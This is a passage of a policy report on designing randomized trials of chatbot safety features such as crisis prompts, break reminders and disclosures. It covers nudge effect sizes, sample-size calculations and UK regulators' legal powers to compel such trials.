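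This split is imprecise, since the two estimates for selective publication, 66% and 77%, have standard errors of 26 and 19 percentage points. The 2020 working paper had concluded that publication bias could account for the whole gap.

Some of the academic results also shouldn't have been in the comparison. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, read the studies with the largest effects. The top three effects came from one experiment in a Swedish supermarket, where someone dressed as an employee talked to shoppers about organic bananas. The control figures were the previous week's sales, so the experiment had no randomized control group. The fourth came from a researcher whose university had found him guilty of misconduct, including falsifying data. The seventh combined the effect of a nudge in school cafeterias with that of hiring a professional chef.

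After dropping the problematic studies, DellaVigna and Linos put the academic average at 6.4 points, still more than four times the government figure. A few bad studies had produced nearly a third of the original gap, and the 70% estimate dates from before the correction. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, though the direction of the finding is secure.

### The dispute over the average nudge

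Mertens and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis around the start of 2022, which led to a more public argument. It combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If 20% of the control arm did something, an effect of that size would mean that roughly 35% of the treatment arm did it.

That July, the same journal published several short replies. In one, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data by averaging several models of how results might have gone missing, giving more weight to those that predicted the data best. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. In the 20% example, 0.04 would be a rise of about one percentage point.

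The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is stronger than their overall result. Their data fitted a small average effect about as well as no effect, and when they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the evidence slightly favoured an effect. The evidence was firmer for two types of nudge: those that give people information had a corrected average effect of 0.00, and those that assist people, for example with reminders, had one of 0.01. Crisis prompts, disclosures and break reminders are mostly of these two types. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, the corrected average was 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive.

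Another reply, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues' *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022), applied three corrections and found average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. It mainly argued that even if the average were 0.08, the effects of individual nudges would range from strongly negative to strongly positive, and researchers could barely predict which would work.

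Simonsohn and colleagues object to such averages altogether. One "environment" category in the nudge reviews combined the organic bananas with "no junk mail" stickers and a carbon fee for economists flying to a conference. Averaging those three effects is little help in predicting the effect of a fourth intervention. Maier and colleagues accepted in a rejoinder that variation is an important issue. Their original reply had already noted that some nudges might work even where the average effect is zero.

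Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises the correction itself, noting that 91% of the effects in the Mertens data are positive. The correction methods assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire, so the methods imply that researchers got many negative results and never published them. But the published results would look much the same if few nudges backfired, most did almost nothing, and some did a lot. The published data can't show which explanation is right.

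The government trials can help because none of their results are missing. About three-quarters of their effects were above zero, most were tiny, and a few were large. This supports Replication Index's description of how effects are distributed, but the average effect was only 1.4 points. Replication Index also estimates an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations among nudges with positive results. That estimate is not much use for planning, because a regulator can't know beforehand whether its feature will have a positive result.

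More recent reviews mostly find small averages, though the size depends on the method:

- Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other measures. The average effect was 0.17 before correction and 0.06 after it.
- *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a synthesis of fourteen nudge meta-analyses with an average of 0.27. One correction left it at 0.29, and another reduced it to about zero.
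- Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that behavioural measures without financial incentives effectively mitigate climate change, once they had adjusted for publication bias.
- Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, cite an average of 0.23 in studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, about half the Mertens figure. (Their review also gives 6.4% as a corrected result for the government trials, but that number is the corrected academic average.)

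### Why the first sites can mislead

Even if researchers publish everything, the first places to try a feature may be unusual. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) studied 111 randomized trials of energy-saving programmes run by the company Opower, involving 8.6 million American households. His predictions for the last 101 sites, based on detailed data from the first ten, were substantially too high.

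Effects shrank partly because energy companies in more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies also began with the households that used the most energy. An early trial's result could therefore be accurate for the customers it studied but a poor prediction for others.

The first chatbot company to volunteer for a trial will probably be unusual too, which could bias the result in either direction. Its users may trust its messages more than most, so the trial would overstate the effect. Or it may already handle crises well, leaving little for a new prompt to improve. A regulator can't assume these errors will cancel out, especially if it has as few volunteers as the FCA. It should at least test the feature on a companion app before writing a rule for such apps.

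Effects also depend on who is in the trial and which outcome it measures. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) analyses 123 nudge trials and two large trials of messages encouraging Covid vaccination. Effects tended to be smaller among people who were already unlikely to act. They were also smaller when the outcome was broad enough to reveal substitution, such as someone doing in one place what they would otherwise have done in another. Both findings are reasons to expect smaller effects from chatbot features, because many people who see a crisis prompt don't want to call anyone, and a user who obeys a break reminder in one app can open another.

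### What to expect from a crisis prompt or break reminder

Since no published trial compares a plain helpline message with no message, a regulator would probably start with the first Koko trial. Its message about barriers to using crisis services raised reported use of them by 9.1 percentage points, or by 4.4 on the more cautious count. A rough calculation from the reported rates gives a confidence interval of about 1.5 to 17 points around the 9.1 figure. The result was therefore only just significant, and selective publication inflates such results the most.

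How much to subtract is a matter of judgement. The correction by DellaVigna and Linos cut the average effect in academic studies by slightly more than half, which would reduce Koko's 9.1 points to about 4 and its 4.4 points to about 2. Applying a correction for a whole literature to one study is crude, but making no correction would be worse. The effect may be even smaller, because government nudges on health averaged only 0.7 points and the Dutch helpline trial of a similar message found no clear effect on clicks. A sensible planning figure would be 1 or 2 points among people who see the message, with a real possibility of no effect.

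A plain helpline message might have a larger effect when users would otherwise receive nothing, because some of them would not know whom to contact. The government trials only weakly support this, since their average effect was 1.4 points when the control arm received no communication and 1.3 points when it received some.

The 39-point gap in the trial of a one-minute exercise should be discounted much more. Most effects in the government trials ranged from a 2-point fall to an 8-point rise. The exercise may well be better than a phone number, but a regulator shouldn't promise anything close to 39 points.

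No small chatbot study has tested break reminders, so there is no early estimate to adjust downward. Government reminders and planning prompts had an average effect of 2.5 points, but they were often for a single action, such as paying a bill. To follow a break reminder, people have to stop something they may be enjoying, and do so again the next day. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a synthesis in which nudges worked less well for health, where people often have to repeat the behaviour, than for food or the environment, although these differences were not statistically reliable. A fall of about 1 point in the share of users with very long sessions seems a reasonable guess.

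Regulators can expect larger effects from features that do more than display a message. DellaVigna and Linos left defaults out of their main comparison, and Szaszi and colleagues, who were otherwise pessimistic, made an exception for defaults in their 2022 reply. On Ofcom's mock video app, automatic skipping worked where a plain warning did not. A session cap that takes effect unless someone changes it may therefore achieve more than a reminder, even if its effect shrinks somewhat.

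### When a small effect is worth having

An effect of 1 percentage point can still involve many people. If a chatbot company shows a crisis prompt to a million people a year, that effect means 10,000 more of them contact a helpline. DellaVigna and Linos make the same argument for the government nudges, which usually cost close to nothing per additional person. With the crisis prompt, the helpline would bear most of the cost.

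DellaVigna and Linos also think that 1.4 points understates what behavioural science can achieve, partly because an agency can test several versions and adopt the best one. That is a good reason to include several arms. However, part of the best-performing version's measured effect is usually due to chance, so the effect is likely to shrink a little after rollout.

Harm also grows with the number of users. If the same prompt made one person in 200 close the conversation and seek no other help, that would be 5,000 people a year. Whether the 10,000 extra contacts outweigh this harm depends on how much danger the people in each group were in and whether the calls helped, neither of which can be measured by counting clicks.

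Some people can also get worse even when the average improves. In their 2025 review, Szaszi and colleagues compare nudges to a sleeping pill that adds eight minutes of sleep a night on average but could add 108 minutes or take away 92. That range assumes the symmetrical spread of effects that Replication Index disputes, so it may exaggerate how often nudges backfire. But some clearly do backfire. In one study the review cites, people given a prearranged colonoscopy appointment were less likely to attend than people who had to book their own.

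The low-cost argument is strongest when a feature mainly reaches people who could benefit. It is weaker for a notice that every companion chatbot user sees every three hours, which might help the few who don't know they are talking to software but upset some of the many who do. The cost of displaying that notice would hardly affect whether it was worth having.

Rare harms are also easy to miss, since a trial large enough to detect a 1-point benefit may be far too small to detect serious harm to one user in a thousand. A regulator relying on the low-cost argument therefore has to look for harm deliberately. The FCA noticed the rise in missed payments in its credit-card trial because it tracked missed payments as well as the debts it hoped to reduce.

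## Choosing outcomes and working out how many users are needed

A regulator should choose the trial's outcome first, because it largely determines how big the trial has to be. Counting clicks on a crisis prompt may require a few thousand distressed users and a week, while counting deaths may require hundreds of millions of users and a year.

### Outcomes for a crisis prompt

Several things must happen for a crisis prompt to prevent a death, and a trial could measure any of them. The easiest to record are also the weakest evidence that the prompt helped.

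| Outcome | Who could record it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Message shown | The chatbot company | Whether the user read it or did anything |
| Link clicked | The chatbot company | Whether the user made contact; calls dialled by hand |
| Helpline reached | The helpline, or the user in a survey | Whether the call helped; help from anyone else |
| Distress days or weeks later | The user, in a survey | People who don't reply; whether feeling better prevents self-harm |
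| Self-harm | Hospitals, or the user in a survey | Injuries that nobody treats or reports |
| Death by suicide | Death registers | Very little, but it is too rare for most trials |

The outcome "message shown" hardly distinguishes one chatbot from another, because every chatbot that Nepal and colleagues audited recommended help at first, no matter how soon it stopped doing so.

Clicks are a better measure, but many people click and do nothing more. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023), in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, ran an ad for the American suicide hotline for 16 days in 2019, aimed at people searching for suicide-related terms. The ad appeared 16,505 times and led to 664 clicks (4.0%) and 101 calls (0.6%). About one click in seven led to a call, so a redesign that attracted curious people could double the clicks without adding any calls. Google supplied only totals, and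 the researchers could not find out what happened to the callers.

A loose definition of success can also make a weak result look strong. For a second campaign, in Australia, Onie and colleagues built a website with personal stories and calming activities. They counted a visit as a success if the person did any of several things, including staying for more than two minutes. The success rate was 1.2% of showings, nearly double the earlier figure, but the two rates aren't comparable because staying on a website for two minutes is much easier than calling a hotline.

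People who say they intend to seek help may not do so. Nepal and colleagues cite a review in which programmes to promote help-seeking improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behaviour. The Dutch helpline trial had the same pattern.

Counting only helpline calls may be too narrow. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help to 89.1% of them, but this had no detectable link with contacting a professional. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting someone they trusted. This is weak evidence that the suggestions worked, because people with supportive friends may have been more likely to get or remember them, but it is still a good reason to ask trial participants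 about help from anyone. The trial's survey should also ask whether the contact was new, since 71.3% of the adults in this study were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication.

Putting people in contact with help doesn't necessarily reduce self-harm. In *Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training*, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts to usual care or to an offer of one of two outreach programmes. According to NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), care management did not reduce self-harm, and patients offered the skills training had a significantly higher risk of it. With a broader definition of self-harm, the increase was about 17% and could have been due to chance. The harm is therefore uncertain, but counting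 only how many patients accepted the training would have given no sign of it.

Contact with any human help within a week is probably the most sensible main outcome for a first trial of a crisis prompt, with distress as a second outcome. A regulator could check part of what users report by giving each arm its own helpline number or web link. The helpline could then count contacts from each arm without identifying anyone, but would miss people who dialled a number they already knew.

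### Outcomes for breaks and disclosures

A break reminder is meant to work in steps: the reminder appears, the session ends, the user spends less time on the service over a month, the user spends less time on all chatbots, and the user sleeps better or feels less lonely. Only the last two steps account for users who switch to another app. Total time on all chatbots doesn't show whether those hours were harmful, which only a survey can measure.

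A disclosure works only if it appears, the user notices it, it corrects a mistaken belief, and the correction changes how attached the user is or how they feel. Nearly all the adults in the British persuasion trial already knew they were talking to an AI, so a disclosure would have few mistaken beliefs to correct in a similar group. Attachment and distress are more useful outcomes, but the regulator has to decide before the trial which changes would count as good. If companion users confide less after a notice, for example, people will disagree about whether those users have gained healthy distance or lost support.

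### The sample-size formula

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a standard formula gives the number of people each arm needs:

n per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of the control arm expected to have the outcome, and p₂ is the share expected in the arm with the feature. The other parts work as follows:

- **1.96** sets the risk of a false alarm. With this value, a feature that does nothing will produce a statistically significant result 5% of the time.
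- **0.84** sets the statistical power, the chance of detecting the effect if it exists, at 80%. Replacing it with 1.28 raises the power to 90% and the number of people by about a third.
- **p(1 − p)** measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies by chance. It is largest when half of people have the outcome.
- **(p₁ − p₂)²** is the squared difference between the arms. Because of the square, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people.

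Suppose 10% of distressed users seek help without a new prompt. In the published academic trials of nudges, the average effect was a rise of 8.7 percentage points. If the prompt had that effect, the top of the fraction would be 0.09 + 0.152, or 0.242. Dividing by 0.087² and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 250 people per arm. In the government trials, the average rise was 1.4 points, and detecting an effect of that size would take about 7,640 people per arm. If a regulator planned for the larger effect and the true effect was the smaller one, its trial would have about a thirtieth of the people it needed.

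The other rows in the next table use a relative change of 10%. Onie and colleagues mention American reports that hotline banners on search pages raised calls by that much in some cases.

| Change to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Help-seeking rises from 10% to 18.7% | 250 |
| Help-seeking rises from 10% to 11.4% | 7,640 |
| Clicks rise by a tenth, from 4.0% of showings | 39,000 |
| Calls rise by a tenth, from 0.6% of showings | 270,000 |
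| Deaths fall by a tenth, from 1% a year | 148,000 |
| Deaths fall by a tenth, from 15 per 100,000 a year | 9.9 million |

The 1% death rate is for people who have recently harmed themselves, and comes from *Prevention of suicide* (Gunnell and Frankel, 1994), a review for the *British Medical Journal*. The review describes a trial of regular contact with former psychiatric patients in which 12 people (3%) in the contact group and 20 (4%) in the other group died by suicide over four years. The difference was not significant. By the formula, a trial would need about 5,300 people per arm to reliably detect a fall from 4% to 3%, roughly ten times as many as this one had.

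The last row uses an illustrative death rate for a general population. It is still too optimistic for a crisis prompt, because most users would never see one. If the prompt reached people who account for a fifth of the deaths and prevented a tenth of those, total deaths would fall by only 2%. Detecting that reduction would take about 260 million people per arm, so regulators should not promise to show that a helpline message saves lives.

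Trials also need to recruit more people to allow for dropout. Van der Burgt planned for 775 participants and expected about 10% to leave, but 36.8% did, and the trial ended with 772 complete responses. That gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 points in clicks, so it would probably have missed a difference of 2 points. At the same dropout rate, a trial would have to recruit about 12,100 people per arm to end with the 7,640 in the table. Recruiting more people makes up for the lost responses, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if the feature itself affects who stays.

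### How many chatbot users are in distress

The formula counts only people who qualify for the feature, and few users qualify for a crisis prompt. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, a figure researchers were still citing in November 2026. At that rate, a trial would have to screen about 10 million users to find the 15,300 needed to detect a 1.4-point rise.

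ChatGPT could supply them easily. It had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). Small companion apps may need testing most, but they are the hardest to test because they have so few users in distress. At the same rate, an app with 20,000 users would have about 30 in a week. Companion users may well be in distress more often, but even ten times the rate would give only 300.

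OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added. OpenAI warns that all these estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

The definition of distress makes an even bigger difference. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. It found that 0.21% involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90% included any mention of mental health. Surveys produce higher figures still because they ask about a longer period. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had ever used a chatbot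 for mental health advice. Most of those users (63.3%) had told nobody, so a trial that recruited through parents or doctors would miss many of them.

A regulator could recruit users much more easily by using a broad definition. But it would then show a crisis prompt to many people who don't need one, which would probably annoy them and would shrink the average effect.

### Errors in deciding who qualifies

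Software has to identify the distressed users, and when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector flags many people who don't have it. McBain and colleagues' classifier caught 87% of the conversations that human reviewers had judged to be about mental health and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. If a crisis detector with the same accuracy screened a million users, of whom 1,500 were suicidal, it would flag about 1,300 of them and almost 50,000 other people, so fewer than 3% of flagged users would be suicidal.

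A usable crisis detector has to be far more selective. If it correctly passed over 99.9% of users who don't qualify, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 people per million, and 57% of flagged users would qualify. Even then, if the prompt raised help-seeking by 1.4 points among people who qualified and did nothing for the others, the average effect would be 0.8 points. Each arm would need about 23,000 people instead of 7,640, and the company would have to screen about 20 million users instead of 10 million.

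Some unnecessary flags are deliberate. OpenAI accepts false positives in its measurements to miss fewer real cases. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses a classifier that flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts, and shows a banner with crisis resources. The banner may do a novelist no harm, but it won't lead them to call a helpline.

Missed cases cause a different problem, because the trial provides no information about people the detector misses. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle or spread across many messages. People who hint at their distress may respond differently to a prompt than people who state it outright.

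The company should run the same detector on every user and record all flags in both arms, including those that trigger no new message. Clinicians could then review a random sample of flagged conversations without knowing which arm each came from. Their judgments would give the share of flagged people who truly qualified for the message, which an analyst needs to estimate its effect on those people.

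### Users, conversations and switching

For all three families of features, it makes more sense to assign each user to one arm for the whole trial than to assign each conversation separately. Assigning conversations produces more data, but the same person may then see the new prompt on Monday and the old one on Tuesday. If that person calls a helpline on Wednesday, nobody can tell which version led to the call.

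The analysis should also count users. Suppose 3,000 people have five flagged conversations each, for a total of 15,000. One person's conversations tend to turn out alike. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 15,000 conversations contain only about as much information as 5,000 conversations with different people. An analyst who ignored the correlation would be far too confident in the result.

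People who use more than one chatbot can distort the result in either direction. Suppose the company's logs show that a break reminder cut the share of users with very long sessions from 20% to 18%, but half of the people who cut down moved their long sessions to another app. The true fall is then 1 percentage point. A larger trial would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this error. The regulator could ask a random sample from both arms about all their chatbot use, or invite them to share the screen-time totals their phones already record.

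A user in the control group may also see a break reminder or a helpline message on another service, which makes the groups more alike and hides part of the effect. Gunnell and Frankel list this contamination among the main difficulties of suicide-prevention trials. The problem will get worse for chatbots as more laws require the same features.

### Fading novelty and health records

People often react to a change on a screen because it is new. A break reminder may work in its first week, but by the fifth users may dismiss it without stopping, while irritation with it may build up slowly. The regulator should therefore publish the effect week by week and take its main measurement late, perhaps in the eighth week. However, the company is more likely to update the underlying model during a longer trial. Novelty is less of a concern for crisis prompts, which most users see rarely.

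A trial usually needs health records to measure self-harm or death. Simon and colleagues worked inside four health systems, where their participants were already patients. A chatbot company may know only a user's email address, so researchers would have to ask users for their names and for permission to look up their records. If one in five agreed, researchers would have to screen about 51 million users, rather than 10 million, to find 15,300 participants. People who agreed would probably also be more trusting, and perhaps less distressed, than those who refused. Hospital records are better for confirming results in a large group of volunteers than as the main outcome of a first trial.

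### Looking for harm

The sample-size formula also shows that a trial can miss a rare harm. If a harm doubled from one user in 1,000 to two, a trial with 7,640 people per arm would record about 8 cases in one arm and 15 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. Detecting the doubling reliably would take about 23,500 people per arm.

An average across all users can also hide harm to one group. Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rank possible replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. Respondents with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that offered crisis resources or a human over replies that kept the conversation going, while those with two or more signs of high risk had almost no preference. Across the whole sample, 21.8% ranked immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% ranked it last. These are opinions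 about an imagined conversation, but they suggest that a forceful prompt might help some people and drive away others, possibly including those in most danger.

Checking every subgroup would create false alarms, because about one in 20 comparisons will look significant even when the feature has no effect. The regulator should name a few groups in advance, such as minors, people who express an intention to act and people who use the chatbot for several hours a day. If a group makes up a tenth of participants, the trial must be ten times as large to measure the effect in that group as precisely as the original trial would measure the overall effect. Few trials can be that large, so the regulator should look more closely at a worrying result in one group even if it isn't statistically significant.

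### Getting more from the available users

Small apps could recruit more users by running a trial together. Each company would assign its own users at random, and the analyst would compare the arms within each company before combining the differences. Comparing one company's reminder arm with another's control arm would mix the effect of the reminder with the effects of other differences between the apps. The companies would need to agree on the reminder's wording, its trigger and the outcome. Even 50 apps with 20,000 users each would have only about 1,500 suicidal users in a week at OpenAI's rate, so recruitment would have to last for months.

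A factorial design tests several features on the same people. One example is the four-arm trial that would separate the effects of the break suggestion and the not-human notice. With about 12,000 users in total, that trial could detect a fall in very long sessions from 20% to 18% due to either message, whereas two separate trials would need 24,000. The saving depends on the messages working independently. Testing whether one message changes the effect of the other takes about four times as many users as measuring an equally large effect of one message.

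Companies' existing records can also reduce the number of users needed. A person's chatting time last month is a good predictor of their chatting time this month, so adjusting for it removes much of the variation that hides an effect. If the correlation between the two months is 0.7, a trial of a break reminder needs about half as many users to detect the same change in average chatting time.

Sequential analysis lets a regulator look at the results while the trial is running and stop early if the answer is clear. However, checking five times at the usual threshold raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. A stopping rule, fixed in advance, keeps it at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The rule can also require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. Trials that stop early for benefit tend to overestimate it, because they are more likely to stop when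 chance has inflated the result. Sequential rules work much better for outcomes recorded quickly, such as clicks and calls, than for those that take six months to appear.

*The role of randomized trials in testing interventions*, a paper on preventing youth suicide, proposes two more designs. One randomizes when each group receives a programme, so everyone eventually gets it. Researchers used it to test suicide-prevention training in 32 schools. A chatbot company could introduce a new prompt this way, starting groups of users in randomly chosen weeks, but the design can't measure effects that take longer to appear than the rollout lasts.

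The other design follows up participants from many completed prevention trials together to see whether fewer of those who received the intervention later died by suicide than of those who didn't. Chatbot regulators could prepare for this by asking participants in every trial for permission to check death records later and by keeping the lists of who was in which arm, since nobody could compare deaths between arms without them. Any single trial would contain very few deaths, and even twenty trials of similar crisis prompts might contain too few to detect a difference.

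## Legal powers to order or authorize a trial

A chatbot company can let a regulator run a trial on its users, but few companies have much reason to agree. Even a company that agrees may withdraw if it dislikes the early results, as one lender did in the FCA's credit-card trial. A regulator therefore needs a legal power to make companies join a trial and stay in it. Ofgem had a power written for this purpose, but it expired at the end of 2022. The closest power now in force belongs to the CMA, the British competition authority, which can make a firm treat some users differently and report the results, but only in connection with its work on digital markets. None of the main British, EU or US federal powers clearly lets a public body order a randomized trial of a crisis prompt or a break reminder.

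Many regulators can demand a company's records, but for a trial they must also be able to make it change what some users see.

| Power | Who holds it | Over whom | Purpose | Can it compel random assignment? | Does it reach chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition 32A, 2017–2022 | Ofgem | Gas and electricity suppliers | Helping customers engage with the energy market | Yes, expressly | No |
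| Section 69, UK digital markets act | CMA | Anyone who can supply relevant information | Digital-markets functions | Probably | Only if the chatbot matters to those functions |
| Schedule 9, same act | CMA or a government minister | Firms in a market found to have a problem | Testing a remedy before making it final | Not mentioned, but probably | Only after a market investigation |
| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom | Regulated online services | Online-safety functions | Not expressly | Some |
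| EU AI Act, Article 60 | National authorities, which approve tests | Companies that apply | Testing high-risk systems before release | No | Few |
| Section 6(b), US FTC Act | Federal Trade Commission | Most companies | Studying business practices | Not expressly | Yes |

### Ofgem's licence condition 32A

The CMA's energy inquiry found that suppliers were well placed to prompt customers to look for a better deal, because they wrote to them regularly, but had little incentive to do so. It therefore recommended that suppliers' licences require them to take part in Ofgem's trials, and drafted the licence wording in *Appendix 13.1* to its report.

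The final text of Standard Licence Condition 32A, set out in Ofgem's *Implementation of Standard Licence Condition 32A*, took effect on 27 March 2017. A supplier had to obey any direction from Ofgem to test, including by randomized trial, a measure that might affect how customers engaged with the market. Ofgem first had to publish criteria for choosing suppliers, then give the chosen supplier at least a month's notice. It could also appoint an outside organisation to run the trial, and the supplier had to follow that organisation's instructions.

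For a randomized trial, the condition required randomly assigned groups, at least one of which did not receive the measure. The CMA's draft had said "randomly selected" groups, which could mean randomly choosing who enters the trial rather than randomly assigning participants to its arms. Only the latter makes the arms comparable. Ofgem also required suppliers to hand over the underlying data as well as the results, and moved the choice of outcomes from the analysis part of the trial plan to the design part. Anyone writing a similar power for chatbots should copy these small drafting changes.

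The most useful clause let Ofgem direct a supplier not to comply with other licence conditions where the trial required it. Energy licences contain detailed rules about what suppliers must tell customers, so an experimental letter could easily break one. Without this clause, the supplier would have to choose between disobeying Ofgem's order to run the trial and breaching its licence.

Some trials of chatbot safety features would conflict with existing law. New York requires companion chatbots to tell every user that they are not talking to a human, so a control arm without the notice would be illegal. An attorney general could promise not to enforce such a rule during a trial, but in California that would only partly protect a company, because SB 243 also lets users sue if a violation injures them.

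A regulator that cannot exempt companies from a legal requirement can still compare versions that comply with it, such as a notice every hour and a notice every three hours. It cannot test whether the required notice works better than no notice. For break reminders, a company could lawfully include a control group that gets none, at least under the chatbot laws, because New York does not require them and California appears not to require them in the first half of 2027.

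### What Ofgem told suppliers to do

Ofgem's *Standard condition 32A* (2017) contains notices of directions issued under the condition, dated 8 June 2017 and with the names removed. In them, Ofgem told suppliers that it would require them to "carry out and refrain from certain activities" as part of a randomized trial of prompts for customers who had not switched recently. The date and purpose fit the trial of letters about cheaper deals, which covered two suppliers.

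Ordering a company not to do something can be essential to a trial. Ofgem's trial plans could list any activity by the supplier that might affect the result. For example, if a supplier had sent its own discount offer to the control arm halfway through, the trial would have compared Ofgem's letter with the discount. A chatbot company could similarly spoil a trial of break reminders by sending users notifications inviting them back.

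Ofgem planned to issue the formal direction late in the process. Before that, it would identify suitable suppliers from market data, ask them about their customers and systems, refine the trial plan with the chosen supplier, and work out which licence rules needed to be set aside. It wanted to design trials jointly where it could but was "prepared to dictate terms where necessary", so the supplier knew during these discussions that it could not simply withdraw.

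### The suppliers' objections

Ofgem received 20 responses to its proposal. Most were broadly supportive, though many respondents wanted voluntary trials first, with compulsion as a last resort. They also accepted that Ofgem might need to compel suppliers to take part in a trial that went against their interests. A trial of break reminders may similarly go against a chatbot company's interests.

Suppliers' main commercial worry was that a letter might work so well that they lost customers. Ofgem promised to spread trials across suppliers and to keep each one no bigger than necessary, so it would not use 200,000 customers if 40,000 were enough. But it did not accept a possible loss of business as a valid reason to leave a supplier out. That seems right, because a regulator that excused every company that could lose business would be left with the companies whose users least needed the feature.

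Other respondents feared that a trial would produce complaints and make them look bad. Ofgem said that each trial plan would include an ethical review and a way to spot harm quickly, and that it might count complaints caused by the trial separately from a supplier's ordinary ones. A chatbot trial could also change the crisis-referral counts that companies must report in California. A regulator could offer to count referrals caused by the trial separately, but it would need the legislature to act because the statute fixes the contents of the report.

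The hardest disagreement was about the condition's scope, which eight respondents thought Ofgem was reading too broadly. Ofgem kept the wording but said the condition did not cover commercial decisions, such as which tariffs to offer or withdraw. It did cover supporting measures, such as training for call-centre staff, and information about those tariffs.

The same line would be awkward to draw for chatbots. Crisis prompts, disclosures and dismissible break reminders are mostly information. A one-hour cap or a less flattering companion changes the product itself, and a company would probably argue that a power modelled on Ofgem's did not cover such changes. Yet the evidence from defaults suggests that they may have larger effects than messages. A legislature that wants regulators to test them should list them in the statute.

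### How the power lapsed

Several respondents had asked for an end date, and Ofgem agreed. The condition was due to expire on 31 December 2022 unless Ofgem extended it after a consultation, which Ofgem never did. Ofgem's *Supply licence simplification* (2026) concludes that the condition stopped applying from 1 January 2023 and proposes marking it "Not in use". Ofgem decided in October 2026 to go ahead and remove outdated conditions, according to its *Proposed changes to simplify the gas and electricity supply licence* (2026).

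Ofgem doesn't explain why it didn't keep the power. A likely reason is that the government had introduced a price cap on default tariffs, which made it less urgent to persuade customers to switch away from those tariffs. In 2019, after the cap took effect, Ofgem paused its plan for a database of disengaged customers. A regulator can easily lose a testing power tied to one policy when that policy changes.

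The bigger obstacle to copying the condition is that it depended on licences. A company legally needs a licence or an exemption to supply gas or electricity to British homes, and Ofgem can change the conditions for all licence holders at once. Chatbot companies don't need any such licence to operate in Britain or the United States. A legislature would have to put the duty to take part in trials directly into law, although it could reuse most of Ofgem's text.

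### Section 69 and changes for some users

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* gives the CMA powers over the largest technology companies. *A new legal dawn for big tech in the UK* (Green, White and colleagues, 2025) explains that the CMA can give "strategic market status" to a firm that has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can then impose specific rules on how that firm behaves.

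Under section 69 of the act, *Power to require information*, in force since 1 January 2025, the CMA may require a person to provide information relevant to its digital-markets functions, including information the person has to "obtain or generate". For that purpose, the CMA may also require the person to perform a specified test, or to vary their usual conduct "in relation to some or all users".

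Together, these phrases describe something very close to an A/B test. The CMA could order a company to show a new screen to some users, keep the old screen for the others, and report what both groups did. The section doesn't mention random assignment, but someone has to decide which users count as "some", and choosing them at random is the obvious way to produce useful information. Nothing in the section limits how the CMA may choose them, so a company would have a weak argument that random selection goes beyond what Parliament intended.

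The power also covers more companies than the rules for firms with strategic market status. Section 69 refers only to "a person", and the CMA can use it both when deciding whether to exercise its powers and after exercising them, so it could in principle send a notice to a firm it has not yet designated. A notice can cover information stored outside the United Kingdom, which matters because most leading chatbot companies are American or Chinese.

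The main restriction on this power is its purpose. The CMA could not easily justify ordering a trial of a helpline message, because whether the message leads a suicidal user to seek help has no obvious connection with market power. It could more easily justify a trial of a disclosure, because one of the act's aims for firms with strategic market status is that users have the information they need to understand a service and decide how to use it. If the CMA designated a company because of its chatbot, it might reasonably test whether users understood what they were talking to, or what the company had instructed the chatbot to do.

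That would still leave out most companion-app companies, because few have the market power that designation requires. Large companies' general-purpose chatbots are not automatically covered either. The CMA left out the Gemini assistant when it designated Google's general search services in October 2025.

### Implementation trials after a market investigation

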